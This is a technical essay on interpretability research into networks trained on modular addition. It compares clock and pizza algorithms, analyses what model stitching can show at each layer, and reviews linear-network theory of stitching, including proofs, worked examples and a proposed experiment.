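Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in an appendix that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. They computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat fell at opposite extremes. Networks with learned attention ranged widely between them and overlapped with those that had constant attention.

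The overlap doesn't show that clocks and pizzas are the same, because this comparison groups networks by architecture. Zhong and colleagues had already found a pizza network among those with learned attention, so one would expect some overlap even if the two algorithms were entirely distinct. The appendix describes the distance between the two kinds of attention as small on these metrics, but its table labels the difference in gradient symmetricity (0.77) "extremely strong". It also concludes that networks with attention are far from vector addition, although the main text identifies their first-layer disc with vector addition.

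The disc and the metrics can both be accurate because they measure different things. The disc describes the values that reach the ReLU layer on actual pairs of inputs. Gradient symmetricity depends on the effect of small changes to the embeddings, which can move them to positions that no actual number occupies. Changing E_a alters the information that attention passes on and, if attention is learned rather than constant, also the weight that E_a receives. Two networks could therefore have nearly the same disc on every actual input and still respond differently to such changes.

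An intervention by Zhong and colleagues suggests that the difference also affects which sums a network gets right. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings, the accuracy of Model A, their typical pizza, fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The accuracy of Model B, their typical clock, did not depend on that difference. When they kept the six leading components instead, Model B got every sum right, while Model A still made errors. If Model B used its disc just as Model A does, it should also make errors on nearly opposite inputs.

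A finding by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may explain why it doesn't. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons combine the simple form with a second-order wave that depends on a + b, the quantity a clock computes. These neurons are active where the others are weak. They might contribute little to the total variance but still supply the answer for nearly opposite inputs, and removing them from a clock network would test this. The explanation also assumes the downloaded networks resemble Models A and B. The pizza file has a group of neurons at frequency 17, the same frequency as Model A's leading circle, but the paper doesn't say whether the files contain those two models.

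In the conference abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write that both kinds of attention produce pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like second-order terms in later layers and the logits. On that view, "clock" and "pizza" refer to stages found in every network, and clock and pizza networks differ in how much each stage contributes.

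Papers from 2026 differ in how they use the terms "clock" and "pizza". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the clock and pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithms, but also cites the work that unifies them. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) also reports both findings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) still treats the pizza as a separate computation and uses distance irrelevance to rule it out. In one set of these checks, all the networks scored about 0.98, above the paper's threshold of 0.6. But these networks receive the two inputs side by side, as MLP-Concat does, so independent phases would also explain the high scores.

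### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) proposed that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The clock would be a special case, since multiplying two rotation matrices gives its two trigonometric identities. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024) trained networks under the same conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead.

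An example with five cards shows how close the two descriptions can be. In the first, a shuffle is a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, and the single 1 in each column shows where the card in that position goes. Multiplying the grids of two shuffles gives the grid for doing one after the other. In the second, the 120 possible shuffles are sorted into sets by where they send the first card. The 24 shuffles that send it to position 3, for instance, form a coset. If one shuffle sends the first card to position 3 and the next sends the card in position 3 to position 2, the combined shuffle sends the first card to position 2. Following all five cards this way identifies the combined shuffle.

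For these matrices, following the first card is the same as computing the first column of the product. A researcher who finds that calculation in a network could reasonably describe it as matrix multiplication or as reasoning about cosets. The matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' proposal need not have this form, so the example doesn't settle what their networks do. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) work toward a common account in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

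McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation. They conjecture that networks trained to combine the elements of any mathematical group will use exact or approximate cosets. Modular addition and permutations are groups at opposite extremes, and the researchers did not test the groups in between.

### "Same algorithm" depends on the level of description

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what each claim compares. McCracken and colleagues refer to neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the solution. They place their universal scheme at the first level and accept that the circuits beneath it differ. By that classification, their result does not show that clock and pizza networks solve the problem in the same way.

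Sager and colleagues instead count two networks as having the same algorithm if both perform the same computation with waves, however many neurons they use. By changing only the training method, they produced one set of networks that effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer and another that used about 254, and they describe both sets as having the same algorithm.

The table compares two pairs of architectures at five levels, based on the evidence above.

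| What one compares | Constant and learned attention | MLP-Add and MLP-Concat |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, after successful training | Same | Same |
| Use of waves at a few frequencies | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first-layer pre-activations | Nearly the same (disc) | Different (disc and torus) |
| Response to small changes in the embeddings | Often different | Different |
| Individual neurons and weights | Different | Different |

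Clock and pizza networks remain useful for testing stitching, but they aren't simply opposites. Researchers have good evidence that typical examples respond differently to changes in their embeddings and fail on different inputs when reduced to one circle, but also that the activations entering the ReLU layer are nearly the same. A successful stitch at that layer may therefore reflect a real similarity, so it shouldn't be counted as a counterexample without further checks.

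The disc and torus networks provide a firmer contrast, at least in how they represent the inputs. MLP-Add adds the embeddings first, so by design it processes 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 identically. MLP-Concat's design doesn't guarantee a torus, but one can check each trained network by counting the directions in which its pre-activations vary. Before anyone described the torus, Zhong and colleagues had also found that adding the embeddings and concatenating them led to radically different results. They warned that the concatenating networks were more likely to lack circular codes, so any pair chosen for a stitching test also needs to be checked for circular codes.

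Even clock and pizza networks are alike at some level of description. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that both carry out the same overall map, from a torus that holds the two inputs to a circle that holds their sum. They write it with the same two trigonometric identities that the clock algorithm uses. Any network that starts with circular codes for a and b and ends with a circular code for their sum must carry out some version of this map, so it specifies how the computation starts and ends, but not the steps between.

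## What stitching says about clock and pizza at each layer

No published experiment appears to have stitched a clock network to a pizza network. The closest is in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which reused parts of networks trained on one modular operation, such as addition, when training networks on another, such as multiplication. The rest of each new network could adapt to the reused parts during training, whereas stitching freezes both halves.

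Without measurements, the best guide is the two algorithms' formulas, which determine what a stitch could achieve at each layer of ideal networks that add modulo 59. Trained networks follow the formulas only approximately, so for them these results are predictions.

### At the token embeddings

Suppose the cut comes right after the embeddings, before the network combines the two inputs. The stitch then receives only 59 different vectors, one for each number. In the main networks of Zhong and colleagues, each vector has 128 values, so the 59 vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, a linear map can send them to any 59 targets, including the receiver's own embeddings, and the stitch fits perfectly with zero penalty. The same would be true of a clock, a pizza or an untrained network with random embeddings, so success at this layer is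 no evidence about algorithms.

Testing the stitch on held-out pairs doesn't help. If 80% of the pairs are in the training set, every number appears in it many times, so training has already covered every vector the stitch receives in the test.

However, trained embeddings may be only barely independent. He et al. found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, removes the frequencies that a network doesn't use. With the settings of Zhong et al., each step shrinks the weights by 0.2%, so over 20,000 steps a component that the gradient never replenished would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁷. An embedding with three circles left effectively has six dimensions. Unless a stitch amplifies the tiny remnants of the other frequencies, it can only rotate, stretch and mix those three circles. It can't turn a circle of frequency 21 into one of frequency 17, because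 waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers.

An untrained sender could therefore stitch better than a trained one, since all 59 of its directions are intact. Some results in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* fit this. Networks learned elementary modular arithmetic even with a frozen random embedding, but failed to learn multiplication with embeddings taken from addition or subtraction networks. Unlike addition networks, multiplication networks in that study used all frequencies about equally.

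### After attention: what an untrained network can already do

Attention combines the two inputs, so a stitch placed after it receives activations for 3,481 input pairs. An affine stitch between layers of width 128 has only 129 parameters for each value it outputs, far too few to fit 3,481 arbitrary targets.

The stitch still has a lot of freedom if the targets are sums. For example, an untrained sender that adds its two random embeddings would match an ideal pizza receiver perfectly at this layer. A linear map that turns each sender embedding into the receiver's embedding for the same number also turns the sum of any two sender embeddings into the sum of the corresponding receiver embeddings. The untrained sender could not match an ideal clock, because the clock's activations are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, which no sum of separate functions of a and b can approximate.

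This affects how to interpret the random-sender control. With a pizza receiver, a full-width stitch could pass the usual test on held-out pairs by building the circles itself, without any help from the sender's training. A better test would select some numbers and leave every pair containing them out of the stitch's training. A stitch that had learned a separate target for each number would fail on the held-out numbers, while one that had learned a map from one circle to another would still work.

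### Clock into pizza

We first assume that attention does all of the clock's multiplication. The sender's activations are then (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), so all pairs with the same answer land on the same point. The pizza receiver's activations for those pairs are averages that lie along a line through the centre of the disc and cancel exactly over all 59 pairs. The best prediction any map can make from the answer alone is therefore the centre, so direct matching explains 0% of the variance, whatever frequencies the networks use.

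Task-loss matching can give the opposite result. A pizza receiver treats its input as the average of two codes and adds their angles. Suppose both networks have the same frequency and the stitch copies the clock's activations unchanged. For 1 + 3, the clock computes the code of 4. This is also the average of the code of 4 with itself, so the receiver adds 4 and 4 and outputs 8. In general it outputs 2(a+b), which is right only when the sum is 0.

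An affine stitch can do better because it can add a constant vector. If it halves the clock's code for a + b and adds half the code of 0, the receiver gets the average of the codes of a + b and 0, so it outputs a + b for every pair. The correct answer's margin over the next best is small when a + b is almost opposite 0 on the circle, but in the ideal formula it is never zero.

Another solution exists if doubling the sender's frequency gives the receiver's frequency or its mirror image. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two published networks that happen to have such a pair of frequencies, and plotted neurons of frequency 21 from the clock network and frequency 17 from the pizza network. Twice 21 is 42, which is the mirror image of 17 because 42 = 59 − 17. Frequencies 42 and 17 go round the same circle in opposite directions.

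The stitch only has to flip the sign of the second coordinate. Write n for the answer a + b and n/2 for the number that gives n when doubled modulo 59. Then

(cos(2π·21n/59), −sin(2π·21n/59)) = code of n/2 at frequency 17

The receiver gets the code of n/2, which is also its own activation for the pair (n/2, n/2). For 1 + 3, it gets what it would have computed for 2 + 2, and for 10 + 50, which leaves a remainder of 1, what it would have computed for 30 + 30. All answers are correct as long as the receiver can add a number to itself, no matter how accurately its neurons double angles in general.

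Direct matching thus finds no relationship between these two sets of activations, while task-loss matching finds a perfect one. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that stitches may produce representations that differ from the expected ones but still yield similar results, and this stitch is an exact example. Balogh and Jelasity test for such stitches by checking whether the stitched activations are unlike any that the receiver produces. Their test would not flag this stitch, because the receiver produces the same activations for other pairs of inputs.

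The stitched network can do better than its receiver. In the single-circle test by Zhong and colleagues, Model A got only 32.8% of sums right, because the average is too short for many pairs. The stitch from frequency 21 always supplies pairs of equal numbers, for which the average is as long as possible. If Model A gets those pairs right with one circle, the stitched network would be right nearly every time, a penalty of about −67 percentage points. With equal frequencies, the stitched network should fail on sums far from 0 and score about the same as the receiver. Neither result would measure how similar the algorithms are.

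### Frequencies matter more than algorithms

With one frequency on each side, a clock can drive a pizza perfectly only if the receiver's frequency is equal to or twice the sender's, counting mirror-image frequencies as the same. The sums can be ordered so that the clock's code goes once around its circle, which an affine stitch turns into an ellipse. A line through the centre of the receiver's disc crosses this ellipse at most twice, so the doubled angle can complete at most two laps. Any other combination of frequencies would need at least three.

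A clock with several frequencies has more options, because the stitch can average codes of different frequencies. For instance, if the sender has frequencies 14 and 3, the average of its two codes for n points at the angle 17n/2, which a receiver of frequency 17 doubles to 17n. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59 when mirror images count once. A clock with three of them, chosen at random, has a 37% chance of being able to drive a given pizza circle in one of these ways, and a clock with five has a 72% chance.

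In this idealised setting, a randomly chosen pizza is less likely than a randomly chosen clock to work with a given pizza circle. A pizza's activations at this layer contain sums of codes but not the angle of a + b, and there seems to be no comparable way to make up for a missing frequency. If the pizza needs the receiver's own frequency, its chance of working is 10% with three random frequencies and 17% with five.

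Stitching in the other direction is less successful. After the clock multiplies the codes, its remaining steps are linear, so opposite points produce opposite logits. The pizza's averages for a given answer lie on both sides of the centre, so if the correct answer has the highest logit on one side, it has the lowest on the other. Without an added constant, a linear stitch can therefore get at most 30 of every 59 pairs right, or 51%. Stitching the frequency-17 pizza into the frequency-21 clock would reach this limit.

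### A test of the rival accounts

All of this assumes that the clock network has the code of a + b after attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc there instead, as in a pizza network. Yip and colleagues describe the clock as multiplying its inputs in the ReLU layer, which would require the codes of a and b to arrive separately, as on a torus. Stitching could help decide between these accounts because they lead to different predictions. In the table, the sender is the frequency-21 group of a clock network and the receiver is a pizza network with a single frequency.

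| Sender's activations | Direct matching, receiver frequency 21 | Task-loss matching, receiver frequency 21 | Task-loss matching, receiver frequency 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (code of a + b) | 0% of variance | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Disc (sum of the codes) | 100% of variance | Succeeds | Fails |
| Torus (separate codes) | 100% of variance | Succeeds | Fails |

Most stitching experiments would report the middle column of results, but it can't be used to distinguish between the accounts. The mismatched frequencies are more useful. If the clock's activations form a disc, the direction of the average is half of the angle 21n, and the receiver doubles it to 21n rather than 17n, so accuracy should be close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

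The published files make this test feasible. McCracken and colleagues identify the pizza file as Model A and plot a group of its neurons at frequency 15, the mirror image of Model A's frequency 44.

A success would still be ambiguous, because the stitch could be amplifying the wave in a + b that a few neurons carry alongside the disc, even if that wave accounted for less than 1% of the variance. It would therefore help to run the test twice, once with all the frequency-21 activations and once with only the two directions in which they vary most. If only the first test succeeds, the clock has both a disc and a weaker encoding of the sum.

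Where the networks are cut also matters. Zhong and colleagues show in an appendix that a skip connection carries the embedding of the second number, b, around the attention layer and adds it to the result. The activations just after attention may therefore contain b's code as well as the sum of both numbers' codes, and a stitch could subtract b's code from the sum to recover a's. The activations of a pizza sender would then contain a torus, which the ideal formula omits. It is safer to compare networks at the inputs to the ReLU neurons, where researchers have measured the disc.

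### At the last hidden layer

After the ReLU layer, both ideal networks encode the answer in the same way, except that the pizza network multiplies the encoding by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. If the frequencies match, a stitch that copies the activations unchanged gives correct answers in both directions, because a positive factor doesn't change which logit is highest.

Direct matching detects the factor. Over all pairs, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| averages close to 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the best linear fit explains

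(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%

of the variance in either direction. Sager and colleagues obtained the same figure when they generated artificial logits with one formula and fitted the other to them. The unexplained 19% has no effect on accuracy in the ideal case.

The stitched network's logits follow the sender's formula rather than the receiver's, because all the nonlinear steps take place before the cut and the receiver contributes only a linear output layer. With a pizza sender and a clock receiver, the logit of c is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), as in a pizza. The hybrid would be classified as a pizza by its distance irrelevance, but would have the same accuracy as a clock. Successful stitching at this layer supports the conclusion that both networks end with the same code for the answer, but it can't show how either of them computed it.

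Networks that run the same algorithm can fail here, as two ideal clocks with no frequency in common show. For any input, each part of the receiver's logits is a wave in c, so the 59 logits average zero and the correct one must be positive to be the highest. The stitch can supply only a constant and waves in n at the sender's frequencies. To get the correct logit, the receiver multiplies these by waves in n at its own frequencies. Because the clocks share no frequency, the products average zero over the 59 possible sums. The correct logit therefore can't be positive for every sum, so the stitched network gets at least one sum wrong.

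This argument rules out a perfect score but doesn't show how far accuracy would fall. Two networks will often have no frequencies in common, though. If each chooses three of the 29 frequencies at random, the chance that they share none is 71%, and if each chooses five, it is 36%. A researcher who paired clocks with clocks without matching their frequencies would see many failures at the same layer where a clock and a pizza with matching frequencies stitch perfectly.

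The modulus affects how often this happens. Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31, which allows only 15 distinct frequencies. Their standard networks needed about seven of them to reach 95% of full test accuracy, so almost any two would share some. Even so, the logits of networks that differed only in their starting weights had a correlation of only 0.45. Their first-layer activations scored 0.57 on linear centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 for activations that differ only by rotation and scale.

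Trained ReLU layers also contain more than the ideal code. The absolute value of a wave, for example, includes a wave at twice its main frequency with a fifth of the strength, followed by weaker ones at higher multiples. A stitch with access to hundreds of neurons could amplify these weak waves to build frequencies that the sender doesn't otherwise use. The problem from the embedding layer returns in the extreme case of a perfect clock, which has only 59 distinct activations at its last hidden layer, one for each answer. If these are linearly independent, a linear map can send them anywhere. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this either, because each has the same activations as some training pair with the same answer, so one would have to hold out all pairs with certain answers.

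### Torus and disc

MLP-Concat, whose representation is a torus, and MLP-Add, whose representation is a disc, contrast more clearly before the ReLU layer. The stitch from torus to disc is exact when the frequencies match. It adds the code of a to the code of b, coordinate by coordinate, and direct matching explains 100% of the variance.

The stitch performs a step that the sender doesn't perform at this point, much as the rule that recovers Bill's subtotal does a calculation that Ann never does. It also makes the hybrid handle nearly opposite inputs poorly, a weakness of the pizza that the sender doesn't have.

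A linear map from disc to torus can't separate the two codes. For a target such as cos wa, the best prediction is (cos wa + cos wb)/2, which explains 50% of the variance. The receiver therefore gets the average of the two codes in place of each one. In normal use, such activations occur only when a = b.

The stitched network can still get every sum right. On the receiver's own activations, the input to a neuron with phases φ₁ and φ₂ is

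2 · cos((w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2)

On the stitched activations, it is

2 · cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos((w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2)

In both expressions, the last factor contains half the angle of the sum, as in a pizza neuron. The receiver's ReLU and output weights can double this angle if the phases are spread evenly and each neuron's contribution to the logits has phase φ₁ + φ₂, the natural counterpart of the 2φ in a pizza network. The hybrid's logits are then proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), the pizza formula.

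The first expression also shows what the torus network gains from having separate phases. Each neuron is inactive at a particular difference between the inputs, and that difference varies from neuron to neuron with φ₁ − φ₂. When the network adds up many neurons, the active ones make up for the inactive ones, so the correct logit no longer depends on a − b. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues found that a network with concatenated embeddings had logits similar, but not identical, to a clock's. On the stitched activations, all the neurons are inactive at the same differences, so the correct logit depends on a − b again, as it does in a pizza network.

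A disc sender thus reproduces only half the variance of the torus receiver's activations, yet the hybrid's ideal accuracy is perfect. In the hybrid, the receiver's later layers carry out a different computation from their usual one. Measuring distance irrelevance would reveal the change, since it should be near 1 for the receiver alone and near 0 for the hybrid.

### An experiment with matched frequencies

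An experiment to test whether stitching detects algorithms would first have to control frequencies. The simplest way is to give all the networks the same frozen embedding, containing the same few circles, and train only the later layers. Networks can learn modular arithmetic with a frozen random embedding, so freezing probably wouldn't prevent learning. Some networks would use constant attention, some learned attention and some concatenated embeddings. The researchers would then label each network individually, using both metrics and the shape of its pre-activations. Removing the skip connection around attention would avoid the ambiguity about what the sender passes on.

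Next, they should isolate one frequency at a time. This keeps the stitch from adding capacity to the hybrid, which Athanasiadis and colleagues also require. A full affine stitch between layers of width 128 has 16,512 parameters, while one between two isolated circles or discs has six. A stitch that small can't learn a separate target for every number or build a missing circle out of random activations, so a random sender becomes a meaningful control again. A stitch with a torus on one side needs a few more parameters because the torus has four coordinates.

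The main comparisons would be as follows.

1. Stitch networks with different algorithms and the same frequency, in both directions, before and after the ReLU layer.
2. Stitch networks with the same algorithm and the same frequency but different starting weights, as a baseline.
3. Stitch networks with the same algorithm and different frequencies, to measure how much frequency alone matters.
4. Stitch a clock into a pizza of twice its frequency, where the circle and disc accounts of the clock disagree.
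5. Replace each sender with an untrained network, keeping the same number of directions.

Each stitch should be trained with both objectives and evaluated on accuracy and explained variance. Task-loss matching needs several starting points, including the least-squares fit. It also makes sense to run every stitch with and without an added constant. For a clock and a pizza of equal frequency, adding the constant should by itself raise the accuracy of a stitch placed before the ReLU from 1.7% to the receiver's own level.

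The penalty should use the isolated receiver's accuracy as its baseline, not the full network's. For Model A with one circle, that baseline is 32.8%, so an accuracy of 33% would be a complete success. Repeating the experiment with three circles together would bring the baseline closer to normal performance, but would require a larger stitch with 42 adjustable numbers.

Holding out a random 20% of pairs makes the test too easy for an additive sender without a skip connection, because 8 + 3 has the same activations as 3 + 8, and the reverse of a held-out pair is often in the training set. Holding out 12 of the 59 numbers leaves 2,209 pairs for training the stitch and 1,272 test pairs that contain at least one new number. For senders that already encode the answer, researchers should hold out 12 answers instead, which removes 708 pairs from the training set.

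Finally, researchers should apply the metrics of Zhong and colleagues to the stitched network, taking gradients with respect to the sender's embeddings. A sender that adds the two embeddings gives 100% gradient symmetricity whatever receiver follows. Because distance irrelevance is less reliable for an ideal clock, researchers should also use a check by Sager and colleagues, who fitted the clock formula to all the logits and then added the pizza formula. Adding the pizza formula raised the explained variance by 0.19 on artificial pizza logits, but by at most 0.0012 on their trained networks. If changing the sender switches a hybrid's logits from one formula to the other with no loss of accuracy, the receiver works with a different algorithm's output.

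## Linear networks, where a successful stitch always exists

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then multiplies the result by another, with no nonlinear step such as a ReLU in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two such networks can produce the same outputs from very different hidden layers. Linear networks are convenient ground-truth cases because one can read exactly what each layer does from its weights and prove whether a stitch will work without training it.

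### Why the stitch cannot fail

Take a sender A and a receiver B that compute the same overall matrix W:

W = A₂A₁ = B₂B₁

The following stitch always joins them without loss:

M = B₂⁺A₂

Here B₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B₂. Given a desired output, it returns hidden activations from which B₂ produces that output or, if that is impossible, the closest output it can. If several sets of activations work equally well, it returns the smallest. For example, if B₂ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, it can only produce outputs whose two numbers are equal. For the output (6, 6), the pseudoinverse returns (3, 3), which B₂ maps to (6, 6). For (8, 2), it returns (2.5, 2.5), which B₂ maps to (5, 5), the closest output it can produce.

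The stitched network computes

B₂MA₁ = B₂B₂⁺A₂A₁ = B₂B₂⁺W = W

The last step requires every column of W to be in the column space of B₂. This always holds because W = B₂B₁, so each column of W is B₂ times the matching column of B₁. The proof's only assumption about A's hidden layer is that A₂ maps it to the correct output.

A small example shows what the stitch does. Let W turn two numbers into their sum and their difference:

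W = [1, 1; 1, −1]

Network A applies the whole transformation in its first layer (A₁ = W) and copies the result to the output. Network B copies its input to the hidden layer and applies the transformation in its second layer (B₂ = W). The table shows each network's values for the input (5, 3).

| Network | Activations before the cut | Activations after the stitch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (8, 2) | – | (8, 2) |
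| B alone | (5, 3) | – | (8, 2) |
| A stitched into B | (8, 2) | (5, 3) | (8, 2) |
| B stitched into A | (5, 3) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |

When A is the sender, the stitch is [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5], the inverse of W. It reverses A's computation, and B then applies W again. When B is the sender, the stitch is W itself. It performs the whole task, because neither the part of B before the stitch nor the part of A after it does any of the task. Both hybrids are perfect, and direct matching finds the same two stitches.

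The random-sender control doesn't help here. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, an untrained first layer almost always preserves the whole input, so the stitch B₂⁺WA₁⁺ still recovers W. A random sender loses information that the task may need only if the hidden layer is narrower than the input.

The receiver doesn't need to have learned the task either. If B₂ can produce every possible output, the stitch B₂⁺A₂ makes the hybrid compute A's function, whatever B computes on its own. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves a general version for squared error, in which the best linear stitch gives the hybrid the same error as the sender when the layers after the cut are linear in both networks. The layers before the cut can be nonlinear, so the result covers the last hidden layer of most classifiers.

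The paper's condition is that the receiver's hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the output. Strictly, B₂ must also be able to reach every output dimension. Ideal clocks with no frequency in common fail to stitch perfectly because they don't meet this second requirement. With three frequencies, the receiver's output layer reaches only six of the 59 output dimensions, and the sender's logits lie outside those six.

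### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of two-layer linear networks that solve a task with the least possible training error. One way to get from one solution W₂W₁ to another is to re-encode the hidden layer with any invertible matrix Q:

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

The first layer now applies Q and the second undoes it. Solutions can also differ in whether the hidden layer keeps parts of the input irrelevant to the task. Braun and colleagues distinguish four families by what their members minimise besides the training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

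| Family | Also minimises | Hidden activations on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the overall matrix W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activations and second-layer weights | Fixed by the data, up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of both layers' weights | Fixed by the data, up to rotation or reflection |

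Braun and colleagues call the almost arbitrary representations task-agnostic and the fixed ones task-specific. In one demonstration, a network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found a solution that gave the correct output for every item but whose hidden activations, plotted as an image, formed an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the activations reflected both the hierarchy and the random codes that stood for the items.

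The same function can thus have different representations. Different functions can also share a representation, since changing only the second layer changes the function but not the hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues also tested how well a linear map could predict one network's hidden activations from another's, which is essentially direct matching. Prediction quality depended mainly on which families the networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. It was worst when predicting a task-agnostic network's activations from a task-specific network's.

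The size of the tasks helps explain this. Each had four training inputs and two outputs. A task-agnostic hidden layer can keep all four inputs linearly independent, and a linear map can then send them to any four targets, as with token embeddings. A task-specific hidden layer uses at most two dimensions, too few to reproduce the activations of a task-agnostic receiver. By the proof above, task-loss matching would still succeed perfectly for every pair that computes the same function, including the pairs for which direct matching does worst.

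### What noise and training select

If so many hidden layers work, one may ask why trained networks so often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues considered three possible pressures. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the hidden layer to task-specific representations. Neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because the error that such noise adds depends only on the overall matrix:

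added error ∝ ‖W₂W₁‖²

Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activations multiply any error in the second layer's weights, and the second layer multiplies any error in the first layer's. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the error that depends on the choice of solution is

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum. Two such networks for the same task have hidden layers that differ by a rotation or reflection, so direct matching could reproduce the receiver's activations exactly even if it could use nothing else. Bansal and colleagues note that researchers can choose the permitted stitches according to which differences they want to ignore. Permitting only rotations and reflections would make the test much stricter, but it would mostly detect which family the networks belong to.

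Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. They approximated its effect by a small penalty on the squared gradients. For a two-layer network with equal noise in every output, this penalty has the same two terms that noise in the weights produces, with different constants. They proved that although almost all the best solutions have unaligned hidden layers, the penalty selects solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale. Consistent with this result, two deep linear networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) became aligned at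 every pair of layers.

However, Ziyin and Chuang show that weight decay breaks the alignment when the two networks receive differently transformed inputs. Training in infinitely small steps also breaks it, because the hidden layers then still depend on their starting weights. A close match between two linear networks may therefore reflect how they were trained more than what they compute.

### Elephants in a ReLU network

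Braun and colleagues repeated the main demonstrations with ReLU networks that classified handwritten digits using 1,024 hidden neurons. They adjusted a trained network's weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change the network's predicted class for any training image.

They also changed networks in ways that preserve every output. They scaled up a neuron's incoming weights and scaled down its outgoing ones, added neurons whose outputs went unused, duplicated neurons and halved their outgoing weights, or changed the weights applied to input directions that never vary. Test error stayed the same without noise. The first three changes made error rise faster when noise was added to the weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Only the last change made the networks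 more sensitive to noise in the inputs.

These networks have a single hidden layer followed by a linear output layer, so the stitching result applies to them. As long as the receiver's output layer can produce any combination of the ten logits, an affine stitch can map activations from the original network to the elephant network, or the reverse, and reproduce the sender's logits exactly. Stitching at this layer would therefore not reveal that the hidden activations had been rearranged.

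### One algorithm or two?

One can argue that two linear networks with the same overall matrix run the same algorithm and only encode it differently. If an invertible Q connects their hidden layers, the layers contain the same information in different coordinates, just as a subtotal can be recorded in cents or euros. Choosing a linear stitch means choosing to ignore such differences, so its success is the correct result.

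The opposite answer is that the intermediate steps differ. In the sum-and-difference example, A's hidden layer already contains the sum and difference, while B's contains only the original numbers, so the same intervention affects them differently. With the input (5, 3), setting the first hidden value to zero changes A's output to (0, 2), where only the sum is wrong. It changes B's output to (3, −3), where both the sum and the difference are wrong.

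Both positions are defensible at their own level of description, but re-encoding can't explain every successful stitch. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and one network's hidden layer holds just the sum while another's holds both numbers. No invertible map connects the two layers, because the sum doesn't determine the numbers. A stitch from the first network to the second still works by sending half the sum in place of each number, which the second network then adds to get the right answer. The two layers share only the information the task needs.

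Whichever answer one prefers, a perfect stitch between two linear networks that compute the same matrix is not evidence that they share an algorithm if every such pair can be stitched perfectly.

Nonlinear steps can remove much of this freedom. A network can replace the hidden values (x, y) with (x + y, x − y) and undo the change later if everything in between is linear. With a ReLU in between, the two versions bend at different places, and no affine map can turn one into the other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to prove a stronger result about networks with ReLU or similar smooth neurons. If one-to-one affine maps exactly convert one network's pre-activations into another's at two successive layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron's nonlinearity at the earlier layer, then the neurons at that layer must correspond one to one, apart from scale.

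They also prove that for networks without redundant neurons, an exact affine match at the final layer almost always forces such a correspondence at the earlier layers. This is consistent with clock and pizza being separate algorithms, since their logits differ by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which no affine map can remove. It is still unknown whether trained networks have little enough redundancy for the theorem to apply. The theorem excludes networks with unread or duplicated neurons, like those Braun and colleagues added.

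### A bound on the stitching error

If the layers after the cut are nonlinear, a perfect stitch may not exist. For this case, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives an upper bound on the error of the best linear stitch. It assumes squared error and a limit κ on how steeply the receiver's later layers respond: if two sets of activations are a distance d apart, the outputs differ by at most κd. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error, and D the mean squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the sender's. Then

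stitching error ≤ R + κ²D + 2κ√(D·R) = (√R + κ√D)²

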